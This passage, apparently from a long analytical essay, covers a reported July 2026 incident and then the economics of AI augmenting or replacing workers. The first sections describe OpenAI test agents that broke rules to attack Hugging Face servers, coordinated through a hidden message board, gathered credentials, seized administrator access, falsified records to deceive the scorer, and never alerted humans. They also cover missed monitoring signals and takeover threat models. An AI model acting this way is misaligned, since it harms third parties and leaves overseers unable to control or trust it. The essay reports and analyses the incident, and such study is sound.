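The agents' instructions allowed them to use only one specified flaw. Many agents recognised in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds, but this rarely stopped them. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90 per cent of the agents active in the group during the main phase of the attack took part in it.

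Some agents did show restraint. A few refused to take part, and one asked the others for permission to email the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the first obeyed. But none alerted a human. Wijk and colleagues searched all of their roughly 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six in which an agent considered doing so.

The cooperation is perhaps more worrying than the rule-breaking. Although the agents had separate tasks and scores, many shared discoveries that didn't help them, and some ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances so that others could use the results. OpenAI believes the models learned to do this when it trained them to work in teams, then carried the habit into situations where OpenAI had forbidden contact.

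OpenAI also found that some agents stopped pursuing their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Theorists of AI takeover have long predicted that a system with almost any goal would have a reason to acquire power as a means to it, and this is a small example. According to the investigators, however, the agents in July were trying to pass a test, not to control a company indefinitely.

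We also don't know how hard the agents would have fought to keep their access. Most of them stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because of an outside process unrelated to the attack. When Hugging Face locked out the others the next day, some noted that they had lost access and wrote that they would wait. The agents also falsified parts of the record of their actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, but these were small tests aimed at deceiving the scoring program, and the agents rarely reasoned about hiding from people. Agents trying to hide from people could have used the same techniques, and investigators might then have found much less.

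The incident is weak evidence of how often models behave this way in ordinary use, because OpenAI had left out many of the safeguards that its customers' models run with. OpenAI later found that running the model with ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But Fattahi (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing on the international report, notes that models are learning to distinguish safety tests from real use. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be.

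### Two months of missed signs

The table combines the two accounts of how the incident developed and how people responded.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity causes an outage, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
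| By 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the affected system, and new agents start exchanging messages again |
| 11 July | Agents gain control of servers at Hugging Face |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks them out |
| 19 July | Agents gain administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, and an alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to the Hugging Face breach |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. The people who handled the outage in July didn't know about the agents' messages or didn't understand their significance. Rebuilding the system erased the messages by accident, but within about a day of the restart, agents with no access to them had found a new way to communicate.

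These were ordinary failures, and OpenAI could have prevented some of them. It already had software that monitors models' reasoning but wasn't using it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The company now requires such monitoring when its most capable models use tools in tests or training. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

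The fourth condition for a takeover didn't hold in July, since people did reverse what had happened, though late. The third held only briefly. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, which shows that a system can get computing power by breaking in even if it would fail a cloud provider's identity checks. But they kept that access for only about two days, and the company hadn't yet seriously fought back. To hold computers for years, a system would need electricity, repairs and replacement chips, which people still supply.

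Agents could avoid this problem by staying hidden inside an AI company, where people would unknowingly keep providing them with computers. If such agents controlled the monitoring software, they could recruit newer and more capable models. The agents' administrator access on 19 July was a step toward this, but an alert exposed them the same day.

Such a group would be hard to investigate even for people who knew it existed. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. It made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. People already need AI to supervise AI, so their ability to reverse a takeover depends partly on the systems that might attempt one.

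### Handing over decisions step by step

Power can also pass to AI without an attack. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies even if AI improves only gradually and no system ever seeks power.

They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well today partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions depend on human work. When a state is funded by taxes on wages, even rulers who care little about their citizens have a reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

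AI could weaken both kinds. If machines do most work better and more cheaply, employers and governments need people less, and people have less money to spend and less to withhold. Competition adds to the problem. A company that insists on human approval for every decision will lose customers to a faster rival that doesn't, so managers may give up control they would prefer to keep.

Kulveit and colleagues point out that the state may not step in, because people's losses of economic and political influence reinforce each other. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying against rules that would protect those workers. A government funded by taxes on AI would also have less reason to listen to people whose work it no longer needs.

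Human disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably on investments or public payments but have less and less say over what the economy does. Growth figures could make this look like a golden age. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford basic needs, for example because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

The argument explains well why good intentions might not be enough. Making each AI system obey its owner wouldn't help, because every owner would still face the same competition. The weakest step is the claim that influence depends on work. Pensioners don't work, yet few politicians dare to ignore them, because they vote and own property. Norway is still a democracy despite getting a lot of public money from oil, but it was a democracy before it found oil, and many states that weren't have used oil money to avoid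 answering to their citizens. So strong institutions may protect people whose labour has lost its value, if those institutions are in place first.

The timing also depends on whether AI keeps improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI remained bad at messy work, employers would still need people, and most of this argument would not apply.

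### Indicators of a gradual loss of control

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats gradual loss of control as an accumulation of small disruptions that weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. In its model, AI comes into wide use and displaces workers, who lose autonomy and finally can't meet their basic needs. The early steps come before the harm, so we could watch for them. Kulveit and colleagues give figures for the first two indicators below, and the other three follow from the definition of dominance as decisions that people can't take back.

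| Indicator | What a change might mean | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of US GDP, about 60% | A fall suggests that people are losing bargaining power | People may own the machines that replace them |
| Consumer spending's share of US GDP, about 70% | A fall suggests that production is serving something other than households | It can stay high while AI chooses what households buy |
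| Share of important decisions that no person reviews | A rise means less oversight | A review may be a formality |
| Share of AI decisions that people overturn | A fall may mean more deference | It may also mean better decisions |
| Time and cost of returning a decision to people | A rise means the handover is harder to reverse | Organisations rarely test it |

Labour's share of income has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, so by this measure gradual disempowerment had not begun when Kulveit and colleagues wrote. This is somewhat reassuring, but wages may lag. Companies can delegate many decisions before they lay anyone off, and by the time labour's share drops sharply, workers may have lost the leverage they need to respond.

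Directly measuring who makes decisions would give an earlier warning, but only scattered figures exist, such as the falling share of code changes that people review at one software company and the rising share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads. As far as anyone knows, both companies can still take those decisions back. That ability is the most important indicator because it separates delegating a task from losing control of it. A bank that lets AI approve loans has delegated a task if it keeps enough trained staff to resume the work within a week, but it has given up something closer to control if it would need three years to rebuild the department.

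### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the assumption that very capable AI will tend to end up in charge. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in control. They distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is its ability to change its environment. People give an AI system power through permissions, money and machinery, which they can withhold.

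On this view, people can control an AI system even if its goals aren't perfect. Engineers already limit the damage from unreliable components with audits, monitoring, fail-safes and minimal permissions. Organisations have reasons to do the same, since accidents are bad for business and they are unlikely to trust a system with important decisions before it has performed well on smaller ones. Cruise, a self-driving car company, had to suspend its service in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and its owner later stopped funding it.

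The July incident is a problem for this argument because nobody gave the agents permission to use Hugging Face's servers. A system that is good enough at breaking into computer networks can turn capability into power by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the incident looks like a normal industrial accident. OpenAI had left out safeguards it already had, people were hurt less than they might have been, and the company then tightened its rules.

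That reply is fairly strong, but the number of agents weakens it. If 1,000 out of 50,000 agents would misbehave without safeguards, a hundredfold reduction still leaves ten. In July a single agent set up the message board that about 1,200 eventually used, so ten could be enough to start something similar. But ten are much easier to catch than 1,000 if somebody is watching.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI can beat experts at persuasion in general. This doesn't refute the narrower prediction, because someone who changes their mind about a policy hasn't necessarily acted against their own interests. To test that prediction, researchers would have to ask people to do something they had good reason to refuse, which would be hard to do ethically.

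Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project answered the essay in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI is spreading much faster than earlier technologies, partly because people can start using a chatbot at work without waiting for their employer to reorganise. They also doubt that people can control systems far more capable than themselves through supervision alone. The claim about AI's spread has held up well for programmers, but less well for the products they release. The claim about supervision concerns systems that don't exist yet, so both sides have to argue from weaker systems.

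Slow adoption only partly answers Kulveit and colleagues. If competition forces companies to hand over decisions to AI, doing so over fifty years instead of ten gives people more time to make rules but doesn't remove the pressure. The main disagreement is about whether oversight helps or hurts a company's ability to compete. The Cruise case suggests that it helps where accidents are visible and the public blames the company. It may hurt where the harm is spread thinly, as when thousands of employers each let software reject job applicants whom a person would have interviewed.

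### Why intelligence scores can't settle the question

A higher score on an intelligence test is evidence about only the first of the four conditions, and it is not always good evidence of that. On 9 July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, while copies of it were exchanging messages with the other agents. Two days later, some of those copies were helping to attack Hugging Face. Anyone relying on the score would have thought the model too limited to be dangerous.

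A far more intelligent model might do less harm if it recognised an impossible task and stopped, or if its developer ran the monitoring software. OpenAI's hundredfold difference came from changing the instructions and software around a model, so a score for the model alone would not reflect it.

Test scores are even less informative about the gradual route to dominance, in which people hand over more and more decisions. For decades, banks have let simple scoring formulas that nobody would call intelligent decide who gets a loan. A brilliant system makes no decisions if it only advises people who can ignore it. To tell whether people are losing control of lending, we would have to look at who can overrule the system, how often they do, and whether the bank still employs anyone who could decide without it.

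## Whether AI augments people or replaces them

The same AI can augment one worker and replace another. Suppose a loan officer consults an AI before each decision and gets through twice as many applications. The AI has augmented her work, but if the bank has no more applicants than last year, it may also dismiss one of her colleagues, and then the AI has replaced him. The advice to see AI as augmenting people rather than replacing them is therefore hard to assess until we know whether it means that AI augments people now, that it will continue to, or that it should.

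### From symbiosis to pro-worker AI

In 1957 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, for instance by looking things up, converting figures and plotting graphs. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he proposed that computers do this clerical work while people set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results.

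He didn't expect the partnership to last forever. He thought machines might eventually outdo the human brain at most of its functions, and that people and computers would work together for a "fairly long interim" before then. One estimate he cited would have left about 15 years to use such a partnership, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

Douglas Engelbart, who later invented the computer mouse, took up the idea in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report for the US Air Force. It treated a person and their tools as a single system that engineers could improve. A shorter version, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. The definition does not cover how much people would be paid for using that capability.

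Economists later made pay central to the debate. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that machines built to imitate people become substitutes for them, so workers lose bargaining power. A government could still share out the wealth, but people whose work nobody needed would have little power to object if it stopped. He also thinks imitating people creates less value than augmenting them. If somebody had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, clay pots and horse-drawn carts, but none of the goods invented since.

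In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They sort technologies into five types.

| Type of technology | Example | Effect on the value of workers' expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down |
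| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster electric cable stripper | Up or down |
| Automating | A robot that installs cables | Down |
| Expertise-levelling | A device that lets a technician measure blood oxygen without a laboratory | Up for newcomers, possibly down for those who did the work before |
| Task-creating | Fibre-optic networks, which electricians must learn to install | Up |

They regard only the task-creating type as unambiguously good for workers. An electric cable stripper makes an electrician faster, but she earns less if the price of installing cable falls by more than the amount of work rises. A tool can therefore augment a person in Engelbart's sense while reducing the value of her work.

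### Better than a person, worse than the better of the two

There is good evidence that AI augments people, if augmentation only means that people do better with AI than without it. Human–AI synergy is a stricter standard, which requires a person and an AI together to outperform either one alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. To compare tests with different kinds of score, they used Hedges' *g*, which apart from a correction for small samples is

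*g* = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

The combinations of people and AI beat people alone by a *g* of 0.64 but fell short of the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.64 means the average combination did better than about 74 per cent of people working alone.

In one study they discuss, people received AI advice on three tasks, and the AI was equally accurate on each. The table shows two of the tasks.

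| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

We can estimate how often people chose the right answer when they and the AI disagreed. If the two make mistakes independently, and one of them is right whenever they disagree, they disagree about 48 per cent of the reviews and 36 per cent of the birds. To reach the combined scores, people must have chosen the right answer in about 60 per cent of the disagreements over reviews and 86 per cent of those over birds. Always following the AI would have been right in 69 per cent of the review disagreements, so people's judgement made the result worse than the AI's alone. With birds, people knew enough to recognise many of the AI's mistakes.

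Most of those experiments used older and narrower systems than today's chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. The 26 October run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also include a score for the AI alone, people with AI did worse, by 0.35, than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

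The pattern has held despite a change of technology, but the new averages are rough. Only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone. Smaller experiments found larger benefits over people alone, which may mean that 0.53 is too high. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage. Because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, it probably contains few results from the models released in 2026.

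Physicians working with AI can do worse than the AI alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with GPT-4 had a median diagnostic score of 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for physicians without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, so the physicians would have scored higher on these cases by copying its answers. The trial doesn't show that a hospital could dismiss its physicians, because it used written cases, in which somebody had already decided what to ask the patient and what to examine.

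People and AI might achieve synergy more often if they worked together differently. In more than 95 per cent of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed in 2024, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. In their 2026 analysis, combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and finds somewhat more synergy where people learned whether their answers had been right. AI explanations were associated with positive synergy when people also got this feedback, and with negative synergy when they didn't. The experiments being compared differ in many other ways, so these findings are more useful for choosing designs to test than for establishing which one works.

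### The developer trials

Laboratory tasks are usually short and unfamiliar to participants. In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial with experienced developers working on open-source software they already knew, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers took about 20 per cent longer when AI was allowed (METR, 2026). They had expected AI to make them faster, and afterwards still believed that it had.

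METR started a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, but concluded in February 2026 that the data were unreliable. A growing number of developers had declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. These are probably the developers AI helps most. Suppose half of all developers save 40 per cent of their time with AI and the rest save 5 per cent. The true average is 22.5 per cent, but if everyone in the first group stays away, the measured average will be only 5 per cent.

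METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*). *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, by the independent analyst TFD (2026), estimated a speed-up of 6 per cent across the sample. The estimate was 12 per cent on tasks that developers had predicted would go much faster with AI, so developers seem to have some idea of where it helps. For the developer who gained most, it was 25 per cent, far below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026, although those engineers were using later models and judging their own productivity.

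The refusals are evidence that developers value AI, but not that it makes them faster. Developers in the first trial misjudged its effect. Some may find the work more pleasant with AI, and others may have become so used to it that working without it feels slow, which would be reliance as much as augmentation.

### Conversations and jobs

Anthropic's Economic Index classifies conversations with Claude as automation or augmentation. Roughly, a conversation counts as automation if the user hands over a task, and as augmentation if the user works with Claude, learns from it or asks it to check something. In the first report, in February 2025, augmentation made up 57 per cent of conversations and automation 43 per cent. Automation was slightly ahead in August 2025, but by that November augmentation led again, by 52 per cent to 45. Automation is much more common among businesses that connect Claude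 to their own software, making up 77 per cent of their use in August 2025.

These shares describe conversations rather than jobs. If a shopkeeper who never employed a secretary asks Claude to write a letter, the index counts that as automation, though nobody has lost work. It counts a manager refining a marketing plan with Claude as augmentation, even if the manager did this instead of hiring an agency and the agency lost a client. The figures also predate the agents of 2026, which can take over much longer tasks.

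Payroll records come closer to showing whether AI replaces people. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen use them to track employment in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service. They called their first paper (2025) *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* because they thought young workers might feel the effects first. Their August 2026 update finds that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs is 19 per cent below that of their peers. Its title begins "No Widespread Displacement", so the gap for beginners is not a sign of general job loss.

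The 19 per cent is also a difference between two groups, which isn't the same as a fall in employment. If the peers' employment had grown by 10 per cent, employment in the exposed group would have fallen by only about 11 per cent:

1.10 × (1 − 0.19) ≈ 0.89

AI could have caused the gap by taking over the simple tasks that employers used to give beginners, while experienced staff kept the work that requires judgement. But technology companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, and beginner hiring is usually the easiest to cut. The first Canaries paper still found the gap when it left out technology firms, which weakens that explanation without ruling it out for other industries. Companies may also have moved routine work abroad. Or they may be hiring fewer beginners because they expect AI to do the work soon, in which case AI is reducing jobs before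 it can do them.

Researchers could better separate these explanations by comparing similar firms that adopted AI at different times. A gap caused by AI should open in each firm around the time it adopts the technology, while one caused by interest rates should open in all the firms at once. Firms that cut hiring in anticipation of AI would be harder to identify, because their gap would open before they adopted it.

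### What happened in chess

Even if AI mostly augments people now, it may not continue to. Chess is a useful case because the whole shift from augmentation to replacement has already happened there.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The following year Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005 an online tournament allowed any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won, beating grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with machines could matter more than skill at chess. People have often cited the result as a model for other kinds of work.

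But the programs kept improving. The best ones now play so much better than any human that overruling them usually leads to a worse move. At normal speeds, a human partner adds little or nothing. People may still contribute something in correspondence chess, where players can use computers and have days for each move, but this is hard to tell because nearly all top games now end in draws.

A little algebra shows why a partner can stop being useful. Suppose an AI is right with probability *a*. A person corrects a share *c* of its mistakes, but also wrongly overrules a share *f* of its right answers. Together they do better than the AI alone if

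(1 − *a*)*c* > *af*

As an AI becomes more accurate, a person who checks its answers can go from improving the results to making them worse, even if she is as good at her job as before. If the AI is right 73 per cent of the time and she corrects half of its mistakes, the two together are more accurate than the AI alone as long as she wrongly overrules fewer than about 18 per cent of its right answers. If the AI is right 99 per cent of the time, that limit falls to about 0.5 per cent, or one right answer in 200.

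The experiments fit this explanation. In the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, people and AI working together outperformed the better of the two alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, and fell short by 0.54 when the AI was better. As AI improves, combinations will fall short on more tasks unless people find better ways to divide the work.

But most jobs are less like chess than this suggests. Chess has fixed rules and everybody agrees what counts as winning, whereas a loan officer may help decide which risks the bank should take. Jobs also contain many different tasks. Brynjolfsson notes that a radiologist does 26 things besides reading mammograms, including comforting patients. He and two colleagues studied 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. That research predates current language models, which might now be able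 to do every task in some occupations, but jobs still involve a mix of tasks.

Keeping some tasks isn't always good for workers, though. Licklider described systems that engineers had meant to be fully automatic, where the remaining people mostly did what had proved too hard to automate. They were there "more to help than to be helped". A radiologist who spends more time with patients because AI reads the scans may have a better job, but a warehouse worker who puts boxes where a robot can reach them probably doesn't.

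Professional chess players kept their jobs because audiences want to watch people compete. A similar preference for people may also protect musicians and athletes, but it is unlikely to protect accountants, since few clients care whether a human prepared their tax return.

### How demand affects the number of jobs

AI can reduce the labour needed for each unit of output and still increase employment. Brynjolfsson gives the example of jet engines, which let each pilot carry far more passengers per hour. Demand for air travel grew so much that airlines employed more pilots.

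The result depends on the price elasticity of demand, *ε*, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. Suppose an industry employs 1,000 translators, wages are its only cost, and AI halves the labour needed for each page. If competition passes the whole saving on to customers, the price also halves. With a constant elasticity, sales are then 2^*ε* times as high, so

new employment / old employment = 2^*ε* × ½ = 2^(*ε* − 1)

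With an elasticity of 1.5, sales rise to 2.83 times their old level and the industry employs about 1,414 translators. With an elasticity of 0.5, sales rise to only 1.41 times their old level and employment falls to about 707. At an elasticity of exactly 1, employment doesn't change.

These figures assume that wages are the only cost. If wages are half of the cost and the other costs stay the same, halving the labour lowers the price by only a quarter. The last column of the table shows the size of this effect.

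| Elasticity | Employment if the price halves | Employment if the price falls by a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +41% | −23% |
| 0.5 | −29% | −42% |

In the second case, employment rises only if the elasticity is above about 2.4. If a company faces no competition and keeps its old price, sales don't change and it needs half as many translators, whatever the elasticity.

Demand may also become less elastic as a product gets cheaper, because people eventually have as much of it as they want. The early signs for software are mixed. AI has helped developers produce many more apps, but total use of new apps hasn't risen.

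More jobs don't always mean better pay, either. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, the number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs in the United States rose by around 60 per cent between 2000 and 2018, while their average earnings fell relative to the rest of the economy. Ride-hailing apps probably explain both changes. With the apps, drivers no longer needed to know the streets or own an expensive permit, so almost anyone with a car could enter the trade. The apps augmented newcomers by letting them do work they couldn't have done before, but made existing drivers' knowledge less valuable.

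The best reason to expect continued demand for human workers is that technology has often created new work. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that didn't exist in 1940. But since 1980, much of this new work has been in professional and technical jobs, which often require more education than the factory and office jobs that machines took over. New work may also be automated later. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, and automation now threatens many of them.

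Past technologies created work for people partly because no machine could do the new tasks. If AI could learn new tasks as quickly and cheaply as a person, higher demand would lead companies to buy more AI instead of hiring. Whether AI continues to augment people therefore depends partly on how general it becomes. In February 2026, Acemoglu and colleagues doubted that AGI was anywhere close.

### The case for steering AI

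Acemoglu and colleagues argue that AI's unreliability makes it better suited to helping people than to replacing them. An automatic system has to be nearly flawless because nobody will correct its mistakes, whereas an expert can ignore a tool when it is wrong. The comparison with tools such as stethoscopes is less convincing, because a chatbot can produce a fluent argument for the wrong diagnosis. People often accept a chatbot's mistakes, so users of an unreliable one also need to be able to recognise bad advice. This argument for augmentation will weaken as AI gets more reliable.

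Brynjolfsson's argument about bargaining power doesn't depend on AI's flaws. He adds that losing work harms not only workers but also their families and whole communities. Employers don't bear most of this harm, so they have too little reason to avoid it. He also notes that the US tax system favours automation by taxing labour much more heavily than equipment.

Companies may automate even when it makes them less productive. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that workers with scarce knowledge can earn more than they would elsewhere, which gives managers a reason to make them replaceable. Suppose a product brings in $100 million after other costs, of which skilled workers get $40 million and the owners $60 million. An automated version brings in only $90 million, but its less skilled staff accept $15 million. The owners get $75 million from the automated version, so they prefer it even though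 the total is $10 million lower.

They also blame the field's ambition to build AGI, which directs money towards machines that match people instead of machines that help them. To illustrate the alternatives, they imagine three tools for aircraft mechanics. The first would let "any kid with a screwdriver" follow its instructions, so mechanics' training would lose its value. The second would help trained mechanics diagnose difficult faults. The third would teach them to maintain spacecraft, work that almost nobody does yet. They consider only the third clearly pro-worker, because even the diagnostic tool might help novices compete with experienced mechanics.

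### Where the line is hard to draw

The economist Joshua Gans finds this definition paradoxical. He notes in *WTF is pro worker AI* that expertise commands a high price because it is scarce, but expanding workers' capabilities tends to make it less scarce. Schools have the same effect. When few people could read, those who could did very well. Universal education destroyed their advantage, but nobody concludes from this that education is bad for workers.

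The spacecraft tool example partly answers Gans's objection, because demand for a new skill can grow faster than the number of people who have it. But Acemoglu and colleagues concede that a later version of the tool could expose the first generation of spacecraft mechanics to new competition, so whether a technology is pro-worker may change within a few years. Gans is right that rejecting every technology that leaves some people worse off would mean rejecting many that are worth having.

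The same device can also augment one person and replace another. The blood-oxygen device in the table above lets a medical technician take a reading that once required one person to draw blood, another to analyse it and a third to interpret the result. It augments the technician and takes work from the other three. With AI, the difference may depend only on how an employer uses it. Acemoglu and colleagues compare an assistant that guides cleaners through their tasks and checks the results with the app Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. They suspect the technology is much the same, and say they can't predict whether employers will eventually use the cleaners' assistant to control workers as well.

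AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) goes too far in concluding that governments can't guide whether AI augments or replaces workers because the outcome depends on millions of business decisions. A government doesn't need to predict what each tool will do to stop taxing a worker more heavily than a machine that does the same job. Gans includes tax reform among proposals with no obvious link to a market bias, but the unequal tax is such a bias. Subsidies for "pro-worker AI" are harder to defend, since officials would have to decide which tools qualify and every company would have a reason to call its product pro-worker.

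Augmentation can also conflict with the interests of customers. If an AI diagnoses some illness more accurately alone than with a physician, insisting on a joint decision protects the physician's role but gives the patient a less accurate diagnosis. There can still be good reasons to keep the physician involved, such as having somebody to hold responsible or maintaining her skills in case the system fails. But a hospital should show that those benefits outweigh the additional mistakes. It could also let the AI read the scans while the physician examines patients, instead of having both make the same decision.

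The word "augmentation" can also hide job losses, because it usually describes the people who remain. Suppose an insurer has 50 clerks, AI doubles what each can do, and the number of claims stays the same. The insurer now needs only 25 clerks. If it surveys its staff a year later, all 25 may truthfully say that AI helps them and hasn't replaced them. The survey leaves out the 25 who left and the school-leavers the company would otherwise have hired.

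An employer that promises to use AI only to augment its staff could make the promise easy to check by publishing the number of people in each role, their pay and the number of beginners hired, starting from the year before it introduced AI. Pay matters because a company can keep all of its staff while their expertise loses value. These figures could be compared with employment at similar firms without AI, since an insurer, for example, may lose clerks because it is losing customers rather than because of AI.
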